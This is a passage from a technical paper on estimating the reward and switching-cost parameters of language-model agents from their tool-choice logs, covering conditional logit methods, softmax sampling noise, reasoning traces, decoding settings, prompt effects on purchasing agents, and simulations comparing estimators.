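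A second theorem covers unbounded attributes. Charles Manski had shown in 1987 that such attributes can identify the parameters up to scale without assuming a particular form for $F$. Chamberlain proves that, even with such attributes, no estimator's typical error can shrink at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ unless $F$ is logistic.

Both theorems cover two-step logs in which choices do not depend on earlier choices. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite the result without mentioning the number of steps, but Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020), in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, show that the number matters. Suppose the odds are a sum of two exponentials, $Q(v) = w_1 e^{v} + w_2 e^{\lambda v}$, and the analyst knows $\lambda$ but not $w_1$ or $w_2$. In three-step logs, the agent uses tool 1 exactly once in three possible histories. Apart from a common factor,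 the context affects the probabilities of these histories only through two unknown amounts, one for each exponential. A weighted sum of the three probabilities is therefore zero in every context, with weights that depend only on the attributes, $\lambda$ and the parameters of interest.

With three steps and continuously varying attributes, this leaves at most two candidate values for the parameters and identifies the ratios between the parameters. So the logit form is not necessary in longer logs. But the alternatives form a narrow family, and an analyst would rarely know $\lambda$.

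### Sampling a single token

Economists who assume logistic noise in human choices usually have no direct evidence for it. When a language model answers in one token, the noise comes from known software, which divides the model's token scores by the temperature and samples from the softmax of the results.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling from the softmax is exactly a logit model with the scores as values. It is equivalent to adding independent noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picking the highest total. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which means it falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws is logistic. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this equivalence to store the noise from one run and replay it after changing the prompt. The noise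 is also independent from step to step, as conditioning requires, because the software normally draws fresh random numbers for each token.

This establishes that the sampling noise is logistic, but not what the scores mean. Conditional likelihood also requires each score to be the sum of a context effect and terms with shared parameters. If a model's scores changed erratically whenever a customer rephrased a request, its sampling noise would still be logistic, but its logs would not identify a stable reward parameter.

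Buchanan and Foster tested whether scores behave like stable values. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, without step-by-step reasoning. They read the scores directly from seven models with downloadable weights and relied mainly on repeated choices for the other five, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model took six consistency tests, in which 1 is a perfect result.

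| Test | Requirement | Results across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the offered labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Rankings from separate pairs do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
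| Continuity | The ranking passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio does not change the odds between the other two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Nine models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. A score of 0.1 on a single pair means that the model is 19 times as likely to choose one of two identical portfolios as the other because of its label or position. But position mattered little when the portfolios clearly differed. In the seven models with readable scores, position determined none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios with equal fitted value.

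The effect of a tool's position in the list does not interfere with conditioning if the agent always sees its tools in the same order, because it is then part of the context effect. If the software shuffles the list at every step and the log does not record the order, the position effect adds noise.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted the value $\mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates of $\beta$ from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. If the standard deviation rose to 35%, the expected return would have to rise to about 11.1% to keep the value the same for the least risk-averse model, and to about 15.2% for the most risk-averse one.

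The method also recovered a value close to the one the researchers had chosen when they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a $\beta$ of 0.0045. They estimated 0.00456 from portfolio pairs the model had not seen in training. Without that training, the estimate for the same model fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the researchers presented the portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences. A hidden prompt with a similar effect would change how strongly risk counts, which is a separate problem from the form of the noise.

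### Reasoning before acting

Many agents write a reasoning trace before they choose, and the trace varies from one run to the next. If the log omits the trace, the probability of each logged choice is an average over all the traces the agent might have written. Even if the choice probabilities given each trace follow a softmax, their average is generally not a softmax with the same parameters.

Suppose the agent's log odds of choosing tool 1 are $a_i$ after tool 0 and $a_i + 1$ after tool 1, so the true switching parameter $\gamma$ is 1. At each step the agent writes a fresh trace, which raises the log odds by 2 or lowers them by 2 with equal chance (invented numbers, here and below). If $v$ is the log odds without the trace, the probability of tool 1 is

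$$P(\text{tool 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda(v+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda(v-2)$$

| $a_i$ | Tool 1 after tool 0 | Tool 1 after tool 1 | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 74.1% | 86.2% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 97.6% | 0.96 |

The last column shows the value the analyst recovers by comparing the histories 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 after an earlier use of tool 0. It should be 1 in every row. With equal numbers of deployments at 0 and 2, the pooled estimate is 0.61, and a different mix of prompts would change it.

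Averaging always moves the estimate towards zero, and never past it, when there are two tools and the traces are fresh and do not depend on the last tool. The sign of an estimated switching cost is therefore more reliable than its size. If the last tool has no effect, the estimate is zero whatever the noise, because the two histories use the same choices in a different order and are equally probable.

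The timing of the reasoning also matters. If the agent writes one plan before the logged steps begin, and the plan shifts every later choice by the same amount, that shift is part of the context effect and cancels out of the conditional likelihood.

Experiments suggest that reasoning traces can contribute much of the variation in choices. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers stopped each trace after every sentence and measured the probability that the model would cooperate or defect. The choice settled after a median of 98% of the trace. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, the games increasingly split into two groups. In one, the model recognised the opponent's strategy. In the other, it mistook the opponent for one that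 always defects and tended to defect itself. Some of that split came from differences in earlier play, which a log would record, so not all of it is noise from the traces.

Once a trace has reached a conclusion, the final token may have little randomness left. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer came close to 1 when vision-language models reasoned and answered a second time with their first attempt still in view. The effect was weaker in a single round of reasoning. If the final token has no randomness left, the distribution of conclusions across traces determines $F$ completely, and nothing in the sampling software makes that distribution logistic. The final answer does not reveal the distribution either. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimates how the likely answer changes during a trace by sampling many continuations from intermediate points,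 and notes that the final answer alone does not show when the leading answer has switched.

Reasoning doesn't simply add noise, however. Buchanan and Foster estimate that when four models could explain themselves before answering, all four responded more strongly to the portfolios' values. Position also had a larger effect in all four, and in one the effect changed direction.

### Decoding settings

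Even an agent that answers with one token may not sample from the plain softmax. With greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. An agent with a constant context effect and a positive switching cost then either moves to tool 1 at once and stays there, or never leaves tool 0. Neither 0, 1, 1 nor 1, 0, 1 occurs, so the ratio can't be calculated. If changing circumstances produce some logs of 0, 1, 1 but none of 1, 0, 1, the estimate is infinite.

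Large differences between scores can have the same effect at ordinary temperatures. Li and colleagues' study of tool descriptions used the providers' default sampling settings. When the task was to create an issue in a code repository, two of the five models always picked a tool with separate input fields over one that grouped them, so no finite coefficient fits those choices.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches $p$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 1, a deployment with $a_i = 0$ is unaffected. In a deployment with $a_i = 1.5$, an agent that has just used tool 1 would choose it again with probability 0.92 without truncation, so the software discards tool 0 and the agent never switches back. That deployment can still produce the sequence 0, 1, 1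 but not 1, 0, 1. Pooling equal numbers of the two deployments gives an estimate of 1.60 for $\gamma$, whose true value here is 1.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats such decoding rules as deterministic changes to the scores, followed by ordinary sampling. On that view, the noise is still logistic, but conditioning fails because the altered scores are no longer the sum of a context effect and a shared parameter.

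Temperatures that differ between deployments cause another error. If half the deployments run at a temperature of 1 and half at 0.5, the recovered parameter should be 1 in the first half and 2 in the second. With $a_i = 0$ throughout, pooling them gives 1.42. If the log records the temperature, the analyst can estimate the parameter separately for each group and multiply each estimate by that group's temperature.

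### Actions made of many tokens

A tool call usually takes many tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Arguments after the tool's name do not affect which tool the agent has chosen, but any text before the name acts like a reasoning trace.

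When some tool names begin with the same token, sampling at a temperature other than 1 can differ from a softmax over whole tools. Suppose search_help, search_web and account have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% at a temperature of 1. The first token is "search" 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them, so "search" comes first 69% of the time. Each search tool rises to 35% and account falls to 31%, so account is no longer the most likely tool. A softmax over whole tools would have raised account to 47%. The log odds of search_help now depend on the context effects of both search tools, and this dependence doesn't cancel.

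An action may also include several tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. Some agents often called two or three groups in the same turn. The analyst could treat each combination as a separate option, which makes seven options for three groups. However, a period in which the agent always chooses the same option contributes nothing to a conditional estimate, and many periods were like this. Two of the four models called the same combination on every turn in 66% of the periods that followed a change in the working group, one did so in 50%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9%.

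### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

With more than two options, the logit model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, the logit model predicts a probability of one third for each option, but we expect the car to stay at one half and each bus to get one quarter.

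A language model's prompt includes the list of options, so adding an option can change the scores of all the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family, where removing a rarely chosen answer could cut the odds of "very important" against "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the property with almost 300,000 calls to a commercial model that classifies text and returns a probability for each option. In the two main datasets, adding one option typically shifted the log odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52, beyond the variation between identical calls. Even added options that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted these odds. Adding a paraphrase of the rival lowered the correct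 answer's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 49%. The shifts were larger, about 0.7 to 1.1, in a small language model that read the whole list in its prompt, and close to zero in a model that scored each option separately.

These failures do not matter if the list stays the same throughout each log and only shifts the scores by a constant, since the context effect then absorbs the shift. They do matter if the list changes partway through a log. Suppose the support agent, which does not plan, gains a web search between the first and second steps, and this raises the log odds of a help search over an account look-up by $\delta$, which would be zero if independence held. The log ratio of 0, 1, 1 to 1, 0, 1 then becomes $\gamma + \delta$.

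Even with a fixed list, similar options can share noise, as the two buses do. Suppose each switch between the three tools carries a penalty of 0.5, so going from the help search to the web search through an account look-up adds 0.5 to the penalty for going directly. At each step, a fresh trace contains an argument for or against searching, which raises or lowers the scores of both search tools by 2. With no context effects, comparing the histories 0, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 2 gives an estimate of 0.08 for the added penalty instead of 0.5. If the prompt adds 2 to the scores of both search tools, the estimate is 0.34. If the traces shift the scores by 4 and there are no context effects, the estimate is −0.22, as though the agent liked the detour. Shared noise between options can therefore reverse the sign of a contrast, which fresh traces could not do with two tools.

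### Which failures the logs can reveal

If every deployment had the same context effect, an analyst could not detect the noise that reasoning traces add. With $a_i = 0$, the reasoning agent chooses tool 1 in 50% of cases after using tool 0 and in 61% after using tool 1. An agent with plain softmax noise and a switching parameter of 0.45 chooses tool 1 at the same rates, so the two agents' logs have the same distribution.

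Noise that isn't logistic can be detected when contexts vary. The analyst can compare estimates across groups of deployments with different typical prompts, as with the continuation values of agents that plan. If the context effect were 0 in one group and 2 in the other, the estimates would tend to 0.45 and 0.78. The analyst would need about 1,300 logs from each group for the difference to be twice its standard error, and more logs if each group contained a mixture of prompts. Without such groups, the analyst can split longer logs by the number of times the agent used tool 1. Under the logit model, the conditional estimate should be the same for every such number. In the reasoning example, it would be larger when the agent used one tool almost all the time.

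Comparing the two pairs of histories that start from different tools is a much weaker check. If the noise is independent from step to step, both pairs give the same log ratio within any one context, whatever the noise distribution. Their estimates can differ only because the pairs weight the contexts differently. With equal numbers of deployments at 0 and 2, the estimates are 0.61 and 0.51, and the analyst would need about 22,000 logs from each starting tool to make the difference twice its standard error.

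None of these comparisons identifies the cause. Estimates would also differ between deployments with different temperatures, or between prompts that change how strongly the agent responds to a switching cost. A plain softmax gives every history some probability, so histories that never occur can be a sign of greedy decoding or truncated sampling. But a very large switching cost would look much the same in a finite log.

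A change in the list of tools is easier to check if the log records it. The analyst can compare logs in which a tool appeared after the first step with logs from similar deployments in which the list stayed the same. If the agent does not plan and the new tool has the same effect in every context, the two estimates differ by $\delta$.

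## The premise that hidden context shifts choices by a constant amount

Logistic noise alone does not make the context effect cancel. In the two-tool model, one number, $a_i$, represents all the hidden context of a deployment. It is the log odds of choosing tool 1 just after using tool 0. The context may favour one tool, but it must not change how much a switch matters, and its influence must stay constant throughout the log. A short state that the analyst can observe, such as the last tool used, must capture everything else that affects the agent's choices. Language-model agents can violate all of these conditions.

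### When context changes how much a reward counts

An instruction in the system prompt to avoid changing tools raises the switching parameter $\gamma$ without favouring either tool, so $\gamma$ differs between deployments.

Suppose half of the deployments have a prompt that doesn't mention switching, with $\gamma = 0$, and half have a strict prompt that discourages it, with $\gamma = 2$. (All numbers for the support agent are invented.) As before, history A is 0, 1, 1 and history B is 1, 0, 1, both after an earlier use of tool 0.

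| Prompt | $a_i$ | $\gamma$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Strict | 0 | 2 | 22.0% | 3.0% |
| Strict, and unfavourable to tool 1 | −2 | 2 | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The mean of the two switching parameters is 1 in each of the following cases. If $a_i$ is 0 under both prompts, A is 2.23 times as common as B in the pooled logs, so the estimate of $\gamma$ is 0.80. If $a_i$ is −2 under the strict prompt and 0 under the silent one, the estimate is 0.30. If $a_i$ is 0 under the strict prompt and 4 under the silent one, the estimate is 1.62, which exceeds the mean.

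The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in the separate contexts:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\sum_i P_i(B)\,e^{\gamma_i}}{\sum_i P_i(B)}$$

Each deployment counts in proportion to how often it produces B, which depends on its hidden prompt. The estimate therefore has no simple meaning as an average, but it always lies between the smallest and largest values of $\gamma$. If switching lowers the agent's reward under every prompt, the estimate is positive.

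Logs that start from tool 1 can reveal the problem. When $a_i$ is 0 under both prompts, these logs give an estimate of 0.30 instead of 0.80, and with about 700 logs from each starting tool, the difference would be twice its standard error. But the check fails if neither prompt favours a tool, because the strict prompt then has an $a_i$ of −1 and both sets of logs give 0.62.

Collecting more short logs doesn't solve this. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite Martin Browning and Jesus Carro's result that such a model is not identified from short histories if each individual may have its own parameters and the distribution of those parameters is unrestricted.

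Aguirregabiria and colleagues require the hidden context to be additive only with respect to the agent's own past, meaning its last choice and how long ago it last switched. Context may interact in any way with circumstances that the agent doesn't influence. For example, if some prompts make the agent more impatient with slow tools, the analyst can still estimate a shared switching cost by comparing steps with the same delay. But the analyst can't estimate the weight on delay, because it varies across prompts.

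### Evidence from purchasing agents

Studies of AI agents that shop or book hotels show that instructions can change the weights themselves. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models from eight providers 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Half of the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three, and the models saw each task in two orders. Kireyev fitted a logit model to each AI model's choices between two hotels, with weights on log price, guest review score and other attributes.

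Five models chose the first hotel listed in at least 88% of cases, so Kireyev did not estimate their preferences. Two more barely responded to price. Among the remaining 21, the price weight ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. All these runs used the same neutral request and an empty system prompt, so the variation reflects differences between models rather than instructions.

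Kireyev also tested six of the models with an added sentence telling them to book for a value-conscious client. The last column below shows how much more per night each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale when the nightly price is $250.

| Model | Price weight | Review weight | Value of a review point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.56 to −2.01 | 1.56 to 1.73 | $70 to $215 |
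| Gemma3 27B | −4.12 to −1.90 | 3.45 to 4.81 | $209 to $632 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.34 to −3.04 | 3.69 to 5.19 | $212 to $427 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.57 to −1.75 | 4.74 to 5.24 | $462 to $748 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.56 to −1.79 | 0.80 to 1.07 | $128 to $150 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.80 to −0.81 | 3.25 to 3.43 | $1,020 to $1,063 |

In the first four models, price counted for less after the sentence was added, which an operator probably wouldn't expect from the words "value-conscious". A change in the noise scale can't explain this, since it would multiply the price and review weights by the same factor. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the price weight shrank by 30% while the review weight grew by 41%. The changes in Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 Mini were small relative to their standard errors.

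Kireyev also presented the hotels as data records instead of prose, which shrank Qwen3 4B's price weight to −0.39. Asking for reasoning before the answer lowered the value of a review point in all five models that Kireyev tested this way. But the models' ranking by price sensitivity stayed much the same under the added sentence (rank correlation 0.89), so comparing two agents under one prompt is safer than assuming that one agent has the same weights under every prompt.

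A direct instruction about price has a larger effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) compared a default shopping prompt with one that told the agent to prioritise price. The price coefficient went from −2.6 to −6.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, from −2.4 to −9.3 for GPT-4.1 and from −2.5 to −7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A 10% price rise cut the odds of choosing a product by about 20% with the default prompt and by 46% to 59% with the price instruction. The weight on the shopping platform's endorsement fell as the weight on price grew, so this was not a change of noise scale either.

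Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that a description of the user can have extreme effects on a model's choices. They gave three models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, at temperature zero. The rooms differed in price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night) and in six other attributes, including club access. They left out four smaller models because their choices mostly followed the order of the options or implied a preference for higher prices.

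| User described to the model | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Business traveller whose company pays | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$92,562 |
| Student on a tight budget | −HK$190 | HK$160 | Always chose the cheaper room |

In the table, Gemini's estimated value of club access for the business traveller is about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This value is the weight on club access divided by the weight on price, so such a large value suggests that price hardly mattered any more. Adding three past choices of expensive rooms to the business description made Gemini's weight on price positive. Even the sign of that weight can therefore depend on the context, so a single weight on price can't hold for all contexts.

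Hidden text about the options can also change the values inferred from choices. When Reusens and colleagues removed the phrase describing the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) therefore calls the value it measures a "prompt-conditional price equivalent" rather than willingness to pay.

All of these experiments used choices with no previous step, so they don't show whether instructions change switching costs as much as they change price weights. An operator could test this by adapting the design of *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which varies the price and quality of a premium product relative to a standard one, under cues that present the purchase as either practical or pleasurable. Its regression has separate terms for the cue's effects on how often the model picks the premium product and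 on the model's sensitivity to price or quality. For switching costs, the operator would randomise both the system prompt and the last tool used. If the prompt only shifts choices by a constant, changing the last tool will change the log odds by the same amount under every prompt.

### When context changes during a log

An agent's context grows as it works. Tool outputs, user replies and notes in memory are added to what the model reads at the next step, and they may gradually make it more likely to choose one tool over the others.

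Suppose the support agent has no switching cost, but the log odds of tool 1 rise by 0.5 at every step. The last choice then has no effect, and the third step contributes the same factor to the probabilities of A and B. What remains is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (a_i + 0.5) - a_i = 0.5$$

The analyst would estimate a switching parameter of 0.5 for an agent that doesn't mind switching. A is more common than B only because A's use of tool 0 comes at the first step, when tool 1 is least attractive.

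Logs that start with tool 1 give an estimate of −0.5 in this example, so a drift that all deployments share is easy to detect. It is also easy to correct by averaging the estimates from the two starting tools. Suppose the true value of $\gamma$ is 1, the drift is still 0.5 per step, and the log odds of tool 1 after tool 0 start at 0 in half of the deployments and at 2 in the other half. The estimates are then 1.43 from logs that start with tool 0 and 0.58 from logs that start with tool 1, and their average is 1.01.

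Drift that differs between deployments is harder to deal with. Suppose there is again no switching cost and the log odds start at 0, but they rise by 0.5 per step in half of the deployments and fall by 0.5 per step in the other half. Both sets of logs now give an estimated switching cost of 0.23, so the check doesn't detect the error and averaging the two estimates doesn't remove it.

Dano and colleagues show that the sufficient-statistic method fails completely when each context has its own linear time trend and the previous choice matters, because the only sufficient statistics are then those that fix the whole history. The softmax denominator has a different value at every step and also depends on the previous choice. For the denominators of two histories to match in every context, the histories must have the same previous choice at every step, so they can differ only in their final choice.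 But then they contain different numbers of uses of tool 1, so the context effect doesn't cancel. Other equations, known as moment conditions, can still identify $\gamma$ from eight or more steps.

Trends are less of a problem if earlier choices have no effect. To estimate the weight on an attribute, such as the presence of an error code, the analyst can compare 1, 0, 0, 1 with 0, 1, 1, 0. In both histories, the agent uses tool 1 twice, at steps whose numbers add up to five, so a constant effect and a linear trend both cancel. Three steps are generally too few for this. More flexible trends need much longer logs, with at least 31 steps for a sixth-degree polynomial.

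The method can also handle hidden effects that change on a regular schedule. Dano and colleagues give an example with quarterly data, where each individual has a separate hidden effect for each quarter. A coding agent that always plans, searches, edits and tests, in that order, would have the same structure if each phase had its own context effect. If the agent had used tool 0 just before, the analyst could compare the tool choices 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 with 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Both histories use tool 1 once in a planning step and once in a searching step, and in both, the only choice made just after using tool 1 is in a searching step. Only the first history uses tool 1 twice in a row, so the log ratio of the first history's probability to the second's is $\gamma$.

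For language models, the record of earlier choices is a likely cause of change. In the hotel experiment, Reusens and colleagues also showed the models three past choices in which the user had always taken the more expensive room. This multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. These were presented as the user's choices, not the model's, but a working agent's transcript fills up with similar records. The change would depend on what the agent had chosen, so a time trend couldn't represent it.

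### When the agent reads its whole transcript

Conditioning compares histories that pass through the same states in a different order, as A and B do. But a language-model agent usually reads its entire transcript before each choice. If every detail of the transcript matters, the state is the transcript, and the agent never returns to an earlier one. The transcripts after 0, 1 and after 1, 0 differ, and remain different however the session continues. No two different histories then pass through the same states and contain the same number of uses of each tool, so there is nothing to compare. Conditioning therefore requires a shorter summary that captures everything in the transcript that affects the choice.

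One possible summary is the last two choices. Let the log odds of tool 1 be

$$a_i + \gamma_1 y_{t-1} + \gamma_2 y_{t-2}$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if the last choice was tool 1, and $y_{t-2}$ is 1 if the choice before that was tool 1. Suppose the agent has just used tool 1 and then tool 0. Dano and colleagues compare the continuations 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0. In both, the agent chooses twice after the pair 1, 0, once after 0, 1 and once after 0, 0. But it uses tool 1 right after 1, 0 in one continuation and right after 0, 0 in the other, so the log ratio is $\gamma_2$.

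The effect of the last choice, $\gamma_1$, cancels along with the context effect because matching the pairs also fixes the number of times that tool 1 directly follows tool 1. Dano and colleagues extend the result to any number of lags, where conditioning generally recovers only the coefficient on the most distant lag. If the last five choices matter, the analyst learns only the effect of the fifth most recent, which is probably the least interesting. Planning doesn't make this worse when only the last two choices matter, because the continuation value then varies only with the last choice, whose effect cancels.

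The analyst could instead ignore the older choice and compare A with B as usual. If the agent used tool 0 in both of the steps before the comparison, the estimate is

$$\gamma_1 - \ln\frac{\Lambda(a_i+\gamma_2)}{\Lambda(a_i)}$$

With $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$, this is 0.57 when $a_i$ is −2, 0.78 when it is 0 and 0.95 when it is 2. The error never exceeds $\gamma_2$. A one-step state is therefore a fair approximation when the choice before last matters much less than the last one and older choices hardly matter.

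This approximation is plausible for an agent whose software passes on only the latest result, or clears the transcript after each task and keeps a record of the last tool. It is much less plausible for an agent that rereads an hour of work at every step. The analyst can partly test it by fitting a model with three lags and checking whether the third coefficient is close to zero, then fitting a model with two lags and checking the second. Even if both coefficients are close to zero, the text in the transcript may matter in ways that a list of tool choices doesn't capture, such as whether a help search found the answer or returned an error.

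### Hidden events during a log

Some of what the agent reads may change during the log without the analyst knowing. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, 25% of cases, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B has the higher reward and that the doctors make a mistake 25% of the time, even though they chose the right treatment every time.

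Conditioning can handle a hidden variable that shifts the log odds if the variable stays constant throughout a log, but not if it changes partway through. Suppose the support agent has no switching cost, but the log omits the customer's messages. The log odds of a help search are 2 when the customer asks about a product and −2 when the customer asks about a bill. Both topics are equally common, and the customer stays on the same topic from one step to the next 80% of the time. Comparing A with B gives an estimate of 0.92 for $\gamma$, although its true value is 0.

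The estimate would be 0 if customers never changed topic, because the topic would be part of the context effect. It would also be 0 if the topic were drawn independently at every step. The estimate moves away from 0 when topics last for a few steps, because they produce runs of the same tool that look like a reluctance to switch.

Logs that start from tool 1 also give 0.92, so comparing starting tools doesn't help. The comparison for the choice before last gives 0.24, but would give 0 if only the last choice affected the agent. The analyst would need about 2,500 logs that begin with 1, 0 for the 0.24 to be twice its standard error, and even then couldn't tell a hidden topic from a longer memory. Recording the topic would be more useful, because the analyst could compare only logs in which the topic stayed the same.

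*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imitator that performs poorly because a variable was not recorded. A driver watches the tail light of the car in front and accelerates only when that car is not slowing down. Drone footage shows the driver's actions and the distance between the cars, but not the tail light. The front car slows down half of the time, so an imitator trained on the footage accelerates at random with probability one half and earns half of the driver's reward.

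The footage would also mislead a method that infers rewards. The distance is always right in the recordings, whether or not the driver accelerated, because the driver always chose correctly. A learner that ignored how the driver chose would conclude that accelerating doesn't affect the distance. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that in their test environments with hidden variables of this kind, every imitation method that ignored those variables failed to learn meaningful behaviour. Their own methods did much better, sometimes better than the expert, but they rely on causal knowledge of the environment to select which observations the learner should use.

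An analyst without such knowledge can at least ask how much information seems to be missing. Benac and colleagues assume that the decision-makers were close to optimal and search for the smallest hidden, episode-specific adjustments to rewards that would make the recorded actions look optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much unrecorded information the decision-makers may have seen, but not what it was. For an AI agent, the assumption of near-optimality may not hold.

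The hidden variable may also be something the agent never sees. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats such variables separately from those the expert observed. For example, heavy traffic on a provider's servers could slow the agent's tools. If the provider also sent some requests to a smaller model at busy times, the traffic would change the agent's choices too. The analyst might then attribute the change in choices to the delay, when the smaller model caused it.

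### When the model itself changes

Replacing the model can change the reward parameter along with the context effect. In PriceBench, GPT-5.4 valued an extra review point at $107, GPT-5.4 Mini at $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano at $500. These are different sizes of model, not successive versions of one, so the results don't show the effect of a routine update, but they do show that models in the same family can have different preferences.

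An update may also change how consistently an agent chooses. Among 18 models scored on a public capability index, Kireyev found a correlation of 0.71 between capability and the size of the price weight, but no clear relation between capability and the value of a review point. If the same pattern holds for updates, a more capable version would have larger estimated weights even if its trade-offs stayed the same.

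If an update comes between logs, pooling old and new logs has the same effect as pooling two prompts with different switching parameters. With $a_i = 0$ throughout, equal numbers of logs from a version with $\gamma = 0$ and a version with $\gamma = 2$ would again give an estimate of 0.80. An update in the middle of a log can act like drift. If there is no switching cost and the new version raises the log odds of tool 1 by 0.5 from the second step on, the estimate of $\gamma$ is 0.5 from logs that start with tool 0 and −0.5 from logs that start with tool 1.

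Both problems are easy to avoid if the log records the model version at every step. The analyst can drop any comparison that spans an update and estimate $\gamma$ separately for each version. If a provider changes a model without changing its name, the analyst can still look for a sudden jump between estimates from different weeks, although operators rewriting their prompts at the same time could also cause one.

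## How conditioning compares with other ways of handling hidden context

Even when all its assumptions hold, conditional likelihood leaves most short logs unused and does not estimate how common each context is. Other methods make stronger assumptions about the contexts or need more access to the agent, but some of them can identify reward parameters that conditioning cannot.

### Simulations with a known answer

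Aguirregabiria and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated decisions about replacing bus engines. This problem has the same structure as the coding agent's choice between keeping its old notes and re-reading the files. In each of 1,000 simulated datasets, a manager with a discount factor of 0.95 looked after 1,000 buses. Maintenance costs rose by 1 for each period since the last replacement and levelled off after three periods. Replacement costs varied between buses according to a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, but the analyst did not know this distribution.

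The table shows the average estimate of the rise in maintenance costs, whose true value is 1, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last two methods use ordinary maximum likelihood, one assuming two types of bus and the other assuming all buses are alike.

| Method | Periods 1–7 | Periods 1–14 | Periods 8–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, levelling-off point known | 1.007 (0.144) | 0.999 (0.080) | 0.995 (0.073) |
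| Conditioning, levelling-off point estimated | 1.007 (0.144) | 0.994 (0.105) | 0.987 (0.115) |
| Two types of bus | 0.978 (0.053) | 0.896 (0.033) | 0.857 (0.031) |
| No hidden differences | 0.620 (0.030) | 0.584 (0.023) | 0.544 (0.023) |

Ignoring the hidden differences understates the effect of age by about 40%. Old engines are mostly in buses where replacement is expensive, so managers keep them, which makes age seem to matter less than it does. Allowing for two types corrects most of this error. This works least well in the last column, where the engines' ages at the start of the data already depend on the hidden replacement costs.

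Conditioning is nearly unbiased, but its estimates vary more than those of the two-type model. Over the first seven periods, the root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread, is 0.144 for conditioning and 0.057 for the two-type model, so the two-type model was usually closer to the truth even though it is wrong. Over 14 periods, with the levelling-off point estimated, the errors are about equal (0.106 for conditioning and 0.109 for the two-type model). Over periods 8 to 21, conditioning has the lower error (0.115 compared with 0.147). With more buses, the error of conditioning would keep shrinking, but the bias of the two-type model would remain.

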